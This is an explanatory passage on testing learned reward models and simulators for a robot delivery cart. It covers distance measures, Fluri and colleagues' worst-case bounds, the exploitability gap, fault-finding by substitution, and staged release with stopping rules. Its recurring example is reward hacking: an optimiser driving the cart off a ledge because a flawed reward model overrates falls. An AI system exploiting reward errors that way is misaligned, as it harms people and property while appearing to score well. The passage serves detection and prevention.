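DARD and STARC need a model of the dynamics, and often the only one available is the learned simulator. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving simulator that never generates collisions. Two reward models that differ only in how they score collisions may then appear equivalent. Including real collisions in the comparison reveals the difference, so the cart's developer should add recorded accidents or falls from a replica.

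They also measured a smaller effect of this kind with the robot arm. Their learned model slightly overestimated the arm's movements, so it placed the arm clearly out of reach of the goal in cases that were really borderline. The reward models differed most in borderline cases, so the distance for the preference-based reward fell from 0.251 to 0.210. The order of the reward models did not change.

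A wrong fall rate can make STARC assign zero distance to two rewards that lead to different decisions. At a simulated fall rate of 0.01, for example, a reward of 10 for a delivery and −100 for a fall has zero distance from a reward of 8.9 for either outcome. These are the same two rewards that demonstrations could not distinguish. At the true rate of 0.05, the cart takes the edge only under the second reward. EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so it would assign the two rewards a nonzero distance.

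### Why a low average error is not enough

Testing the reward model on more data like its training data doesn't remove the danger. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues analyse when a low error guarantees a good policy. They measure the reward model's error as the average of |R̂ − R| over the training distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. They measure regret as

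(best return − policy's return) / (best return − worst return)

so it runs from 0 to 1. They call a training distribution safe, for an error limit ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to an optimal policy with a regret below L.

If the distribution gives every state and action some probability, a small enough ε makes it safe. It is sufficient that

ε < [(1 − γ)/√2] × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest probability) × L

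The smallest probability makes this impractical. With 10,000 equally common combinations of state and action and a regret limit of 0.1, ε has to be below about 7 in a million even in the most favourable case. Fluri and colleagues show that the limit on ε can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

For a fixed ε, many training distributions are unsafe. If a policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it uses have a total probability below ε in the training data, a reward model can greatly overrate that policy and still meet the error limit. If at least 1/ε policies have regret of at least L and no two of them share a state-action pair, no training distribution is safe.

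Suppose falls make up 5 in 1,000 of the cart's labelled frames, and a reward model scores them at +20 instead of −100. The average error is 0.005 × 120 = 0.6, about half a per cent of the 110-point range. But an optimiser would select the worst available policy, which is to drive the cart off the edge.

These are worst-case results, in which a distribution counts as unsafe if it allows even one bad reward model, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. But they prove similar results for preference learning and for training that penalises a policy for straying from a trusted one. They also assume that the policy is optimal under the true dynamics, so errors in a learned simulator would add to the problem.

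### Optimising against both models

An average can't rule out such a policy, so the developer should search for one at least as hard as the deployed system will, using the simulator and the reward model together. People then watch the highest-scoring behaviour. They may see the cart hovering beside the ledge, or earning reward by turning back and forth.

The lowest-scoring behaviour is also informative and should include a fall. If the lowest-scoring clip the optimiser can find shows the cart parked sideways in a corridor, either the simulator can't generate a fall or the reward model doesn't penalise one. ReQueST shows people both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring clips during labelling. Reddy and colleagues suggest that labelling can stop when people agree with the reward model's scores for both and find it hard to judge the clips whose predicted rewards are most uncertain.

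Yu and colleagues recommend carrying out a safe subset of the highest-scoring behaviour in reality, or in a trusted simulator, and reporting the failure rate and the exploitability gap:

gap = return predicted by the model − real return

The predicted and real returns are both for the policy optimised inside the model. Suppose the cart's simulator never generates a fall and its reward model is correct. The optimiser chooses the edge route, for which the model predicts a return of 10. The route's real return is 4.5, so the gap is 5.5, and the policy's real return is 1.5 lower than the inner route's.

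The developer needs both of those numbers. If a simulator overestimates the value of every route by 5, the cart still takes the inner route, so the gap of 5 does no harm. If a simulator values the edge route correctly but predicts enough false falls on the inner route to lower that route's estimated value to 4, the cart takes the edge route. The gap is then 0, but the cart loses 1.5 per trip.

The real return has to come from people or from a trusted count of falls and deliveries. If the learned reward model scores the real trips and gives a fall a score of 0, the edge route appears to earn 9.5, and the measured gap shrinks from 5.5 to 0.5.

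Measuring the gap takes many trips because falls are rare but greatly reduce the return. The return of a single edge trip has a standard deviation of about 24, so 100 trips give the average only to within about 4.7 points, at 95 per cent confidence. Getting within 1 point takes about 2,200 trips. Running only a safe subset leaves out the behaviour most likely to have a large gap. The developer can test that behaviour on a replica over foam instead.

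Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty papers and found "essentially no work" that reports this gap. A few papers report something related, such as the difference between real and simulated success for policies chosen in advance. The count is based on each paper's main reported measures, not a full audit of appendices.

### Finding the fault by substitution

When a policy does badly, the developer can find out why by replacing the learned dynamics and the learned reward with true ones, first together and then one at a time. The true dynamics can come from a replica or a trusted physics simulator, and the true reward from people's scores for each event. If optimising with both true parts produces a bad policy, the optimiser is at fault. Otherwise, the developer does two more runs, each with one true part and one learned part, to separate the effects of errors in the learned dynamics from those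 in the learned reward.

| True dynamics, learned reward | Learned dynamics, true reward | Likely fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good policy | Bad policy | Simulator | Record more near the failure and retrain |
| Bad policy | Good policy | Reward model | Collect new labels, after checking the clips |
| Bad policy | Bad policy | Both | Repair the simulator first, then relabel |
| Good policy | Good policy | The two together | Inspect the highest-scoring clips for images that the reward model misreads |

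The second row needs careful interpretation because a reward model misled by a simulator stays wrong after the developer replaces that simulator. The matched labels from the first test can show whether the simulator originally caused the error. The reward model may also fail simply because the test with the true dynamics uses real images, which it has not seen before. To check this, the developer can have the reward model score generated copies of the same trips.

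If nobody can optimise a policy under the true dynamics, the developer can still score finished trips in four ways. Suppose the simulator generates no falls and the reward model scores a fall at 0.

| Edge trips | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 10 | 10 |
| Real | 9.5 | 4.5 |

Correcting the simulator first reduces the predicted return by 0.5, and then correcting the reward reduces it by another 5. In the opposite order, correcting the reward has no effect, and correcting the simulator reduces the predicted return by 5.5. When both models are wrong, there is no single right way to divide the total reduction between them, so the developer should report all four numbers.

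### Staged release and stopping rules

A policy that passes these tests can go into use in stages, each of which limits the consequences of anything the tests missed. A plan for a cart that uses the edge route could look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| Stage | Move on after | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Light replica on a low step over foam | 81 edge trips without a fall | The replica falls |
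| Real cart on the ledge, with a tether and a supervisor | 100 trips in which the real and predicted distances to the edge stay close | A wheel goes over the edge |
| Deliveries in dry weather only | 500 edge trips without a fall | The cart falls, or comes close to the edge too often |
| Deliveries in all weather | No end point | The same conditions apply |

When the cart stops, it should go back to the inner route, which is known to be safe. After a fall, the developer should find out what happened before sending the cart out again. A fall doesn't prove the policy is bad, because even an acceptable fall rate means some falls.

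The developer should fix these numbers in advance, as with the simulator's pass marks. Yu and colleagues also advise keeping some tasks hidden until the final evaluation. For the cart, that could mean a ledge that no developer has used for training or tuning. The developer should also limit the number of attempts. At a fall rate of 0.05, the replica has a 1.6 per cent chance of passing the 81-trip test in one attempt, but a 15 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten. After any change to the simulator, the reward model or the policy, the cart should return to the first stage, because the earlier trips tested a different system.

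Stopping rules based only on falls trigger late, so the developer should also count near misses. Suppose the simulator predicts that a wheel will come within 5 cm of the edge on 1 trip in 20, and the rule stops the cart if this happens on 4 of the first 20 trips. If the prediction is right, the rule has a 1.6 per cent chance of stopping the cart by mistake. If the real rate is 1 in 4, it has a 77 per cent chance of stopping the cart, possibly before anything has fallen.
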